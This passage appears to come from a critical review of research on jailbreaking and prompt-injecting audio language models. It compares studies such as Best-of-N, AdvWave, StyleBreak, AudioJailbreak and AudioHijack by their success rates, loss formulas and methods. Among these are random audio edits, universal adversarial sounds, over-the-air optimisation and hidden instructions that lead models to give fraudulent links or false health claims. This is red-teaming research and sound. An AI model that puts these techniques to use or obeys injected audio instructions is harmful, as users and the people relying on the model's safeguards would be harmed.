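Two annotators rated every recording. They heard the original and then the altered version, and judged whether the second added only natural background noise. The test is demanding in one respect, because the annotators knew which recording had been altered and could compare it with the original. However, two people are very few for a claim about listeners in general, and the paper does not report how much they agreed. To support the word "indistinguishable", the team could have mixed real car horns with optimised ones and asked listeners to pick out the fakes.

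The question also puts the text attacks at a disadvantage. Annotators have to decide whether a recording adds only background noise, and GCG, BEAST and AutoDAN add spoken words, so they can hardly score well. Someone who heard a fluent BEAST prompt without the original might find nothing odd about the sound, even if the words were strange.

A more basic objection to the stealth claim is that only the suffix is disguised. It may pass for a car horn, but the harmful request before it is clearly audible in plain English. Any reviewer who listens to the recording hears someone ask how to hack a database, and transcription software produces the same request in text.

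The stealth loss could still help in narrower circumstances. A filter that looks only for unnatural noise might let the recording through. A reviewer investigating why the model complied might also dismiss the horn as street noise and blame the model's safety training. But a user who sends audio straight to an open model has no filter or reviewer to get past, and can drop the stealth loss.

A disguise would be most valuable to a third party who adds sound to someone else's conversation. The victim's request would be harmless, so no suspicious words would give the attack away, and people in the room might well ignore a distant horn. White-box AdvWave isn't designed for this use. It computes each suffix for one known request, and Kang and colleagues didn't test whether a suffix still works after a different request.

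### Why the black-box version did better

Peng and colleagues found that the black-box version of AdvWave outperformed the white-box version on the three models that Kang and colleagues had attacked, with average success rates of 93.3% and 81.2%. In principle, white-box attacks should be stronger, because an attacker with a model's weights can do everything that a black-box attacker can and more.

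The white-box figure agrees fairly well with the original results. Peng and colleagues' plain spoken requests had an average success rate of 29.0% on the same three models, so the white-box attack added about 52 percentage points. It added about 55 in Kang and colleagues' own test. The two teams used different requests and judges, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the attack works, although it may be partly a coincidence.

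The black-box version probably does better because it can replace the entire request and uses the judge's scores to guide its search. The white-box version has to keep the original words and optimises for a particular opening to the model's response, without using the judge's scores, so it can obtain that opening and still fail as a jailbreak.

So the comparison doesn't show that gradients are of little use against audio language models. An attacker with access to the model's weights could rewrite the request and then optimise a suffix for the new version, or optimise several suffixes and keep the one the judge scored highest. Kang and colleagues tested neither combination.

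The 81.2% measures vulnerability to manipulation of the audio signal, unlike JALMBench's headline figure for AdvWave, but it covers only three open models and no commercial ones.

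## Which attacks use features that only speech has?

Changing only the voice that reads a harmful request has little effect on the average success rate, but it can change which requests succeed. Some attacks exploit this by submitting dozens or hundreds of audio versions of the same words until one works. Others combine an expressive voice with new wording, so measuring the voice's contribution requires a control experiment.

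### The same requests in other voices

To test whether the voice matters, Peng and colleagues generated JALMBench's 246 requests in a male and a female American voice, in three other English accents and with three more text-to-speech systems. Six volunteers, a man and a woman from each of three groups (Chinese, Indian and white American), also recorded every request. The average success rate over the 12 models stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 22.1% for the default voice. The table shows the results for five of the models, in per cent.

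| Model | Default | Human speakers | British | Indian | Australian | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| SALMONN | 38.6 | 33.5 | 19.1 | 35.8 | 34.6 | 39.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
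| Average of all 12 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 23.4 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the voice has minimal impact. That is true of the averages, but the British accent changed the results for individual models. The overall figure stayed at 22.1%, although SALMONN gave harmful answers to about 48 fewer requests and Spirit LM to about 31 more.

Qwen2-Audio's rate doubled from the default voice's level with both the male and the female synthetic voice, so something about those voices other than gender must explain the increase. The figures for human speakers are averages over six people, so differences between individuals may not show in them.

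SALMONN may have refused more requests in a British accent, or it may have misunderstood more of them. Peng and colleagues did not measure comprehension separately for each accent. They suggest that a shortage of training data explains both why accents other than American tend to raise the success rate and why other languages lower it. Both explanations could be true, since unfamiliar speech might weaken either refusal or comprehension, but then a shortage of training data doesn't predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

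*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) also found small average effects, using 159 harmful requests from another list, HarmBench. Varying the accent or emotion of a synthetic voice raised the success rate on two Gemini 1.5 models by at most 5 percentage points. Single edits to the recording, such as adding echo or background music, had similarly small effects on all the models tested this way.

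Changing the language has a larger effect. Peng and colleagues translated the requests into nine languages and used Google's software to read them aloud. The average success rate fell from 22.1% in English to between 6.5% (Russian) and 18.9% (Chinese). But on eight of the 12 models, at least one of the nine languages gave a higher success rate than English. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese and 25.2% in Korean, and VITA-1.5's from 14.6% to 31.7% in Chinese. Choosing the best of nine languages after the fact exaggerates the benefit a little, but chance is unlikely to explain increases this large.

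Translation replaces every word, so we can learn little from these results about the effect of the voice. JALMBench doesn't include typed versions of the translations, which would show whether the models are vulnerable in Portuguese generally or only in spoken Portuguese.

### Trying many edits of one recording

*Jailbreak-AudioBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, applies a fixed set of edits to spoken requests. In the version that Peng and colleagues reproduced, each request has 18 variants:

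- four shifts in pitch
- three levels of extra volume on the first verb
- three patterns of rising intonation
- two changes of speed
- three kinds of background noise
- three synthetic accents

Each variant changes only one property. Peng and colleagues don't explain how they combined the 18 results, but they presumably counted a success if any variant worked.

Best-of-N, the attack that Hughes and colleagues designed, changes six properties at once and chooses the changes at random. The properties are speed, pitch, volume and the loudness of three background tracks (speech, noise and music). For each attempt, a program draws six numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. It converts the first three into edits as follows:

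$$\text{speed} = 2^{1.5x_1}, \qquad \text{pitch shift} = 20x_2 \text{ semitones}, \qquad \text{volume} = 10^{3x_3}$$

The other three set how loud the speaker is relative to each background track. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ were all 0.25, the recording would be about 30% faster and five semitones higher, with 5.6 times the original amplitude. The program submits the edited recording and GPT-4o judges the response. If the response is harmless, the program draws six new numbers, without using the earlier results, and tries again.

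With up to 7,200 attempts per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 59% of requests against Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% against GPT-4o's Realtime interface (72% in the paper's introduction) and 87% against DiVA. Hughes and colleagues used recordings of human speakers and read every response that GPT-4o had flagged. They counted a response as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

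Peng and colleagues reran Best-of-N with 600 variants of each request. The table compares it with the plain requests and the 18 fixed edits.

| Model | Plain request (%) | 18 fixed edits (%) | 600 random edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 69.5 | 81.3 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| SALMONN | 38.6 | 92.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 34.1 | 85.4 |
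| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| DiVA | 7.7 | 11.8 | 85.3 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 32.1 | 89.8 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 58.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 5.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 97.6 |
| Average | 22.1 | 54.2 | 88.9 |

The 18 fixed edits hardly affected the two commercial models. Six more requests succeeded on GPT-4o-Audio and nine more on Gemini-2.0. With the 600 random edits, most requests succeeded on both models. Successful searches took 57.7 attempts on average, so an attacker would usually need far fewer than 600.

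Neither attack changes the words, so the increases come from the edits and the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues separated these two effects by submitting the unedited recordings up to 500 times. With the same number of attempts, Best-of-N succeeded three times as often as repetition alone on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In JALMBench, the models always choose the most probable token, so an open model should give the same answer each time it receives the same file, and repetition without edits would achieve almost nothing.

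Best-of-N also works on text, however, so the weakness it exploits isn't specific to speech. Hughes and colleagues ran a typed version that scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters occasional characters. It succeeded on 87% of requests against GPT-4o after 7,200 attempts, compared with 71% for the spoken version on the Realtime interface. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the spoken version did 10 percentage points better. Speech adds many more possible variations to the large number that text already allows.

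### How much faster new wording works

Hughes and colleagues also combined the audio edits with new wording. In a loop similar to PAIR, GPT-4o wrote and refined a passage that an attacker can place before many different requests, and a synthetic voice then read it aloud. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Best-of-N with such a passage needed 31 attempts to reach the success rate that had taken 6,000 attempts without one. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it needed 24.

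The best introductory passage worked on 76.7% of requests to Flash without any audio edits, a higher rate than Best-of-N reached on Flash with 7,200 attempts and no passage. An attacker who can write a good passage therefore has little need for thousands of edits, at least on these two models.

Hughes and colleagues tested the same 164 machine-written passages typed and spoken, a comparison that the studies of black-box AdvWave lack. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average success rate was 5.4% typed and 33.8% spoken, and 161 of the passages succeeded more often when spoken. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the averages were 1.4% typed and 5.8% spoken.

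The gap on Flash is hard to dismiss, but the way passages were selected may exaggerate it. The loop kept passages that worked on Flash in whichever form it was testing, speech or text, so if most of them came from the spoken runs, they would be expected to do better in speech. The loop did not select passages for Pro, where the gap was much smaller in percentage points. The result is good evidence that speech can make refined wording more effective on some models, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

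### Choosing edits from earlier results

AJailBench, the benchmark that Song and colleagues introduced in *Audio Jailbreak*, chooses audio edits with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next. Best-of-N ignores earlier results.

AJailBench starts from text jailbreaks read aloud. Many of these succeeded without any edits, as judged by Song and colleagues' refusal-phrase rule, so only the increase over the original success rates shows what the edits add.

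Bayesian optimisation works best when similar settings give similar results, which may not be the case here. Hughes and colleagues took successful recordings for Gemini 1.5 Flash and made the original speech 10% faster before applying the same edits. The chance that a recording would work again fell by a factor of ten. If that is typical, the success of one edit is little guide to whether a similar one will work.

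### Why a search can succeed when no single voice does

A voice with a low average success rate can still help an attacker who tries many voices, if different voices succeed on different requests. Suppose an attacker has 100 requests and 25 voices, and each voice succeeds on four requests, a success rate of 4%. Trying every voice on every request still gives 4% if all the voices succeed on the same four requests, but gives 100% if no two voices succeed on the same request.

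The audio results are closer to the second case. Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random combinations of edits to all their requests, and no combination succeeded on more than 4% of them against either Gemini model. The best universal combination they found by hand succeeded on 5% of requests against Flash and 8% against Pro. Searches that chose edits separately for each request succeeded on 71% against Flash and 59% against Pro. They found no significant relationship between the edits that worked and the subject of the request.

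Randomness in the model's answers also helps the attacker. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted recordings that had worked once, the recordings worked again only 15% of the time on average, with a median of about 2%. Many of the successes were therefore unusual answers to recordings that the model would normally refuse. This hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

The success rate keeps rising as the number of attempts $N$ grows. Hughes and colleagues describe the trend with a power law,

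$$-\log S(N) = aN^{-b}$$

where $S(N)$ is the share of requests broken within $N$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the audio results at 7,200 attempts with an average error of 2.5 percentage points. The formula approaches 100% as $N$ grows, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually break any request. Their data can't confirm this, because some requests may resist every edit and the curve has no term for them.

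A developer who tests a few accents and finds little difference therefore learns something about how the model responds to ordinary users with those accents, but not much about how it responds to an attacker who can try hundreds of spoken versions of a request.

### Emotion, age and gender

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), published at the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI in March 2026, predicts which voice suits a request in order to make the search more efficient. It combines seven emotions, five age groups and two genders into 70 styles. GPT-4 rewrites the request to express the chosen emotion, and a text-to-speech model imitates a reference recording with the chosen emotion, age and gender. A small neural network, trained on 200 AdvBench requests, learns which style to choose for each request. Li and colleagues tested it on 50 other requests with three attempts each.

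The experiment adds the parts of the attack one at a time, which helps separate the effect of the wording from that of the delivery. The last column is the average over the four models.

| Input | Qwen2-Audio (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) | MERaLiON (%) | Ultravox (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, original wording | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Typed, emotional wording | 8.9 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
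| Spoken, original wording | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Spoken, emotional wording | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| The same with a random voice style | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| The same with a learned choice of style | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 | 26.9 |

Emotional wording added nearly 8 percentage points on average whether the request was typed or spoken, so that part of the attack doesn't depend on speech. It may not depend much on emotion either, because GPT-4 was also told to make the sentence more complex and more like a question, which could make any request sound less blunt.

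The random voice styles added about 7 points. Most of this came from MERaLiON and Ultravox, while the two Qwen models gained less than 3 points each. The learned choice added almost 8 more points, but these can't all be attributed to the voice, because choosing an emotion changes both the wording and the delivery. The network may partly be learning which rewording works best.

The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. The figures in the table come from a classifier that checks whether the model answered directly. Li and colleagues found that Ultravox often agreed to help without giving harmful content. The full attack raised the average from 4.5% to 16.6% under a second judge, based on Llama Guard, that checked for policy violations.

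In separate tests with the original wording, emotional voices raised the success rate by 9.1% on average. Elderly voices had rates 13.3% higher than children's, and male voices 8.3% higher than female ones. These figures appear to be percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that models resist attacks in higher-pitched voices better.

Other results don't fit that explanation well. Peng and colleagues found average rates of 23.5% for a male voice and 23.4% for a female one, and Hughes and colleagues found no clear trend when they changed the pitch of recordings. Li and colleagues may still have found a real difference on their four models, since the studies used mostly different models and Peng and colleagues had only one synthetic voice of each gender. But children's voices might also score lower because the models understand them less well, and a count of harmful answers can't rule that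 out.

Li and colleagues then tried the styles they had learned from Qwen2-Audio on GPT-4o, without adapting them. Adding the styles raised the success rate by 2.1 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the attack. This suggests that some of what the network learned applies to other models, though these increases again include the effect of the emotional wording.

### Persuasive voices

*Now You Hear Me* by Yu and colleagues reports the highest success rate for an attack in an expressive voice, 98.26%. In the abstract, they attribute it to a narrative format delivered in synthetic speech, but in the detailed results it comes from black-box AdvWave on AdvBench requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same attack in an ordinary synthetic voice succeeded 89.6% of the time, so the expressive voice added at most about 9 percentage points.

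Yu and colleagues based the speaking styles they tested on psychological research into persuasion. One sounds firm and authoritative, and another sounds warm and cooperative. The instructions to the text-to-speech software vary pace, pitch, emphasis and sometimes accent together, so the results don't show which of these matters.

In the AdvWave experiment, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring style in each round. If it submits every style in every round, the expressive version made several times as many attempts as the ordinary one over the same 30 rounds, and the extra attempts could explain some of the 9-point difference.

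The DeepInception experiment gives a cleaner comparison because only the voice telling the story changes. The table averages the results over three lists of requests.

| Model | Neutral voice (%) | Range over five styles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 48.1 | 53.6–56.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.3 | 84.8–89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.5 | 74.4–76.6 |

Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as 10 to 20 points across models. Averaged over the five styles, it is about 7 points on GPT-4o, 14 on Qwen2.5-Omni and almost zero on Gemini. The Qwen2.5-Omni figure is uncertain because the paper's tables give different results for the neutral voice on AdvBench. In another comparison, the paper labels the expressive results as those of the authoritative style, but the numbers match the best of the five styles on each model.

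When the wording contained no jailbreak, the voice made hardly any difference. On the plain requests from JailbreakBench, an urgent tone raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. In another test on GPT-4o, 5% of typed requests succeeded, compared with 6% of spoken requests in either a plain or an authoritative voice. The main text claims that delivery alone can serve as an attack, but the results support an appendix's conclusion that it isn't enough to overcome the models' safety training. On these models, an expressive voice seems to make a working jailbreak somewhat more effective, but it can't replace one.

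It is also unclear whether the models respond to persuasion. Yu and colleagues argue that models react to authority or warmth in a voice much as people do. Hughes and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini were poor at identifying emotions from speech, which counts against this, although a model might react to a tone that it can't name. Testing equally unusual but unpersuasive deliveries, such as a bored or sing-song voice, would show whether persuasion matters or any departure from a neutral voice has the same effect.

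### Splitting a request between text and audio

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang and colleagues introduced the speech-specific jailbreak (SSJ), which uses typed text and a recording together on models that accept both. The text contains the request with one harmful word missing, and the recording spells out that word letter by letter. Neither part contains the whole request, so the model has to combine the two.

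Peng and colleagues measured an average success rate of 45.4% across 12 models. The rate was 93.9% on Gemini-2.0, 72.0% on Qwen2-Audio and 34.6% on GPT-4o-Audio, all far above the rates for plain spoken requests. On the three models with discrete encoders, it was between 0.8% and 5.7%, well below the rates for plain requests. Those models may have failed to recognise the letters or to combine them with the text.

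Li and colleagues found an average of only 4.5% on their four models. They report that the models tended to repeat the spelled-out word instead of answering, which fits with more than half of the responses containing no refusal phrase. The choice of models can't fully explain the gap between the studies, because both tested Qwen2-Audio, and Li and colleagues found a rate of 8.0% where the other study found 72.0%. The studies also used different requests and judges, and the results may depend heavily on how the typed part of the prompt tells the model to use the letters.

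The attack needs an audio channel, but it doesn't use accent, emotion or tone. It may work because the harmful word never appears in the text, or because the model treats the letters as a puzzle. Testing a typed version with the word spelled out in separate letters would help distinguish these explanations, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a test.

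## Do optimised sounds work on other models and through loudspeakers?

Optimised sounds rarely work on unrelated models, but researchers have made some that work with many different requests and some that still work when played through a loudspeaker. The attacker has to account for these conditions while computing the sound. Attacks like white-box AdvWave instead fit each sound to one request on one model and submit it as a file.

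### Why a fitted sound is fragile

A white-box attack optimises a sound to make a chosen opening to the model's reply likely in one exact context. A new request changes the input that comes before the sound. When Chen and colleagues optimised a sound to follow one harmless question on Qwen-Audio and then placed it after other questions, the success rate fell to almost 0%.

An optimised sound exploits how one model processes audio, and another model processes it differently. White-box AdvWave, for example, moves each frame of its sound close to one of the cluster centres in SpeechGPT's discrete encoder. Another discrete encoder has different centres, so the same sound would produce different tokens. Even identical token numbers would have different meanings in its language model. Separately trained continuous encoders also differ in which small changes to the waveform affect them most.

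A room changes the waveform. The microphone picks up the direct sound followed by fainter copies reflected from the walls and furniture. If a room had a single echo, half as loud as the direct sound and 10 milliseconds behind it, the microphone would record

$$x'_n = x_n + 0.5\,x_{n-160}$$

at 16,000 measurements a second. Each value that the attacker chose would have half of an earlier value added to it. Ordinary speech usually stays intelligible under such changes, but a perturbation may depend on a fine pattern that the echoes destroy.

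### One sound for many requests

AudioJailbreak, the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, deals with unknown requests by averaging the loss over many recordings. For the third-party attack, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\left(M(x^u_i \,\|\, (x^0+\delta)),\, y\right)$$

where $x^u_1, \dots, x^u_K$ are everyday questions. At each step, the program draws five questions at random from a large collection, so the sound can't depend on the wording or length of any one of them. The tests then use other questions.

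When the user is the attacker, the program averages over ten harmful requests at each step and adds the same perturbation to every recording. Each request has its own target opening. The perturbation has to stay small in this case, because the model must still understand the request to answer it.

The paper's introduction reports that these universal sounds succeed on Qwen-Audio at least 87% of the time when the attacker controls the whole prompt and at least 76% of the time in the third-party case. An appendix extends the first test to eight models, all with continuous encoders. The table compares using a separate sound for each request with using a universal one.

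| Model | Separate sounds, per attempt (%) | Universal sound, per attempt (%) | Universal sound, any of ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 82.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Mini-Omni | 40.3 | 35.3 | 75.0 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 48.7 | 50.9 | 73.9 |
| SALMONN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.6 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 53.6 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| BLSP | 69.2 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| LLaSM | 85.8 | 44.0 | 69.2 |
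| Average | 70.5 | 52.4 | 65.9 |

Universal sounds succeed less often than non-universal ones, by about 18 percentage points per attempt on average and by far more on Qwen2-Audio and BLSP. The headline figures come from Qwen-Audio, one of the two models on which universal sounds worked best.

The Qwen-Audio figures also seem to rest on very few requests. Chen and colleagues started with 50 harmful requests but left out any that a model answered without an attack. In their transfer tests, every any-of-ten rate for Qwen-Audio is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that only eight requests remained. The same reasoning suggests that three remained for SALMONN. Chen and colleagues suggest that universal sounds beat separate ones on Qwen-Audio because the separate ones overfit, but the any-of-ten difference (100% against 87.5%) is probably a single request.

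### What counts as success for a third party

When the attacker controls the prompt, the attack succeeds if a classifier judges that the response fulfils the harmful request. In the third-party case, the response only has to begin with a phrase that the attacker chose. In the main experiments, this phrase was a rude refusal to answer a harmless question. This harms the user, who gets a rude reply instead of help, but it doesn't give anyone dangerous instructions.

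Chen and colleagues also made Qwen-Audio begin its responses with encouragement to self-harm or a false claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19. Each of the nine phrases they tried appeared in at least 88% of attempts.

When each question had its own sound, the third-party attack succeeded almost every time on all eight models, while the attacker-controlled version had success rates as low as 46%. Chen and colleagues point out that producing a fixed phrase is easier than writing a coherent harmful answer. They add that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests but rarely covers rude replies to ordinary ones.

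In the basic third-party attack, the added sound contains a spoken instruction to give the attacker's chosen reply. Anyone in the room could hear it, so Chen and colleagues also tried speeding it up or replacing it with innocent speech, a sound effect or music. The same disguises work for a user who wants a harmful answer. When music replaced the spoken request, the perturbation alone had to steer the model to the harmful subject, and 86.9% of attempts on Qwen2-Audio succeeded across all 520 AdvBench requests.

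Thirty people then listened to three recordings of each kind. They judged 83% of the undisguised attacks to contain harmful instructions, but heard no instructions in 90% of those built on sound effects or music. The question was about instructions, so listeners who chose "no instruction" may still have noticed that the music sounded distorted.

### What a universal sound seems to encode

A few months before AudioJailbreak appeared, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, had already described universal audio jailbreaks, although Chen and colleagues write that no earlier attack was universal. Gupta and colleagues worked with SALMONN-7B, which accepts a recording together with a typed prompt. They adjusted a recording $x$ to make the model write 66 insulting sentences $t_i$, about particular groups and about humanity in general, while leaving the typed prompt empty:

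$$\min_{x}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{66} \log P(t_i \mid x)$$

The attacker later attaches this recording to a typed harmful request that was not used in the optimisation. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 140 requests that SALMONN refuses without the recording. Some ask for insults and others concern illegal activity or physical violence, so they could check whether a sound optimised for one kind of harm also weakens refusal of others. They report that their perturbations generalise across prompts, tasks and the recordings that carry them. To test generalisation across recordings, they optimised a one-second burst of noise to precede four recordings, then placed it before a fifth.

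SALMONN is useful for studying how a model processes such a sound, because its two audio encoders have readable outputs. Whisper transcribes speech, and BEATs labels sounds with terms such as "hammer" or "human sounds". Gupta and colleagues recorded Whisper's transcript and the five most likely BEATs labels throughout the optimisation. They conclude that the most effective perturbations encode first-person toxic speech that people can't hear.

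This is plausible, since a language model that receives abusive speech may continue in the same style. If so, the perturbation works partly like the hidden phrases that Carlini and Wagner planted in recordings for a speech recogniser, and an ordinary voice speaking the same words should have a similar effect. However, a recogniser can transcribe meaningless noise as words, so a transcript alone doesn't prove that the words cause the jailbreak. The insults may also reflect the target sentences, in which case a sound optimised for an agreeable opening, as in AdvWave, might not contain any.

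The choice of model limits the result too, since SALMONN's language model, Vicuna, is easy to jailbreak.

### Moving a sound to another model

In the AdvWave preprint, Kang and colleagues submitted audio they had optimised on SpeechGPT to GPT-4o's speech interface. They report that it performed poorly, but give the figures only in a chart. They also describe text attacks read aloud as performing poorly, although one of these, AutoDAN, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-4o, so "poorly" doesn't necessarily mean close to zero.

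Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test. They optimised sounds on each of their eight continuous models and submitted them to the other seven and to two discrete models, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. They could not optimise sounds on these two because AudioJailbreak needs gradients, which discrete encoders block. The table's last column averages the results over all the models used to optimise the sounds.

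| Target | Sounds optimised on the target, per attempt (%) | Sounds from other models, per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 82.5 | 12.3 |
| Mini-Omni | 40.3 | 14.7 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 48.7 | 8.3 |
| SALMONN | 100.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.6 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 53.6 | 20.4 |
| BLSP | 69.2 | 37.4 |
| LLaSM | 85.8 | 2.0 |
| SpeechGPT | – | 2.5 |
| ICHIGO | – | 24.1 |

Success fell from about 70% to about 14% per attempt, close to the 10% that Peri and colleagues found for reused perturbations. The rates for BLSP and SALMONN look better than most, but they appear to be based on 13 and 3 requests, respectively.

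Sounds optimised on one model didn't always work on a related one. Sounds from Qwen-Audio never succeeded on Qwen2-Audio, its successor from the same company. Sounds from LLaMA-Omni never succeeded on Qwen2-Audio either, although both models' encoders derive from Whisper. Chen and colleagues suggest that Alibaba's private training data makes Qwen2-Audio harder to attack with sounds from other models, but they don't test this.

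The optimisation may have contributed little even to the attacks that succeeded. The perturbations had no effective size limit in this test, so they could change the recording a great deal, and the paper doesn't compare them with random noise of the same size.

GPT-4o-Audio never gave a harmful answer when the attacker controlled the prompt. In the third-party case, the attack succeeded on 13% to 34% of questions, depending on which open model the sounds came from. An attack counted as successful if any of ten attempts produced the rude refusal. Chen and colleagues used only the undisguised version on GPT-4o-Audio, so a bystander could have heard the instruction.

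The optimisation still seems to help the attack. In one example, a user asks how many stars the solar system has. GPT-4o-Audio answers correctly when the ordinary spoken instruction follows the question, but gives the attacker's phrase when the optimised version follows instead. The difference from the 0% result may be due more to the task than to the sound, since OpenAI's safety training and filters are unlikely to block a rude answer to a question about astronomy.

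### Playing the sound in a room

To prepare a sound for loudspeakers, AudioJailbreak simulates many rooms during the optimisation. A room impulse response $r$ describes the echoes that a single click would produce between a particular loudspeaker and microphone. Convolving a recording with it, written $\otimes$, adds those echoes to the whole recording. The third party then minimises an average over $J$ simulated rooms:

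$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathcal{L}\left(M\left(x^u \,\|\, \left((x^0+\delta) \otimes r_j\right)\right),\, y\right)$$

The program draws five room responses at random for each step, so a pattern that works only without echoes or with one set of them will have a high average loss.

Chen and colleagues tested the sounds in a real room with an air conditioner, a ticking clock and noise from outside. The tests again allowed ten attempts. On Qwen-Audio, the success rate was 88% (probably seven requests out of eight) when the attacker controlled the prompt. In the third-party case, it was 100% or 70%, depending on where the loudspeakers stood.

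The third-party attack failed every time when it was optimised without the simulated rooms, even though Chen and colleagues placed no limit on the size of the perturbation. In earlier attacks on speech and speaker recognition, making the perturbation larger had often been enough. VoiceJailbreak, which Shen and colleagues built from spoken fiction, worked about as well over the air as when uploaded, without any such preparation. It relies on words, which survive echoes much better than perturbations do.

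The third-party attack succeeded much less often at greater distances. Across eight open models, 66% to 84% of attempts succeeded at one metre, 40% to 68% at two metres and 22% to 44% at three. However, for six of the eight models, the success rate fell by exactly 16 percentage points between one and two metres and by exactly 24 between two and three. Separate measurements would rarely agree so closely, so the results need independent replication.

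Gupta and colleagues also played their jailbreaks aloud and recorded them with a phone in a quiet room. They report that the jailbreaks still worked in simulated real-world conditions. Neither study reports playing a sound optimised on one model through a loudspeaker to a different model, which an attacker would need to do against a closed commercial device.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

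A third party can attack without being near the victim, by altering a recording that the victim later asks an audio language model to summarise or identify, such as a meeting or a song. This is a form of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model processes for a user. The model's response can be harmful without breaking any safety rule, for instance if it sends the user's calendar to a stranger.

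Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the designers of AudioJailbreak, studied this threat in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* with an attack called AudioHijack. The attacker knows the weights of an open model but not what the user will type or say. AudioHijack alters the recording so that the model begins its answer with a sentence the attacker chose, such as a promise to search for something, and then acts on it.

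Like AudioJailbreak, it averages the loss over many user requests, in this case 100. It also adds a term based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \max(\kappa - W,\; 0)$$

$W$ is the average attention from the target answer to the altered recording, and $\kappa$ is a minimum for $W$. The term penalises sounds that receive little attention compared with the user's request. In an experiment on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, sounds optimised for one request produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of trials with new requests. Sounds optimised for many requests did so in more than 77% of trials. Adding the attention term raised the rate by a further 1 to 14 percentage points, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over many requests.

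AudioHijack also offers an alternative to AdvWave's two phases for discrete encoders. Like the straight-through estimator, it keeps the rounding when computing the answer. For the gradient, it replaces the chosen token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left((-\lVert v-c_k\rVert + g_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left((-\lVert v-c_i\rVert + g_i)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $v$ is the frame's vector, $c_k$ is a cluster centre, $g_k$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how evenly the weights spread. (The published formula also takes the logarithm of each negative distance, which is undefined and probably a slip.) In the earlier toy example, with centres at 0, 1 and 4, $\tau$ set to 1 and no noise, a frame at 0.4 has weights of 54%, 44% and 2%. Moving the frame to 0.45 raises the weight of the centre at 1 from 44% to 46%. The chosen token is still the one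 at 0, but the program can detect from the weights that the change was in the right direction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, of which three had discrete encoders, nine had continuous encoders and one was a hybrid. For each model they used ten target sentences and 100 new user requests. The target behaviours included refusing to help, spreading false information and giving the user a fraudulent link. The average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the type of behaviour.

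SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates of 15% to 42%. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to its having only 1,000 audio tokens. The other two discrete models, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, have more than 16,300 each, and the attack worked well on both. If they are right, a discrete encoder offers protection only when it is coarse. That coarseness may also partly explain why SpeechGPT was the hardest target for white-box AdvWave.

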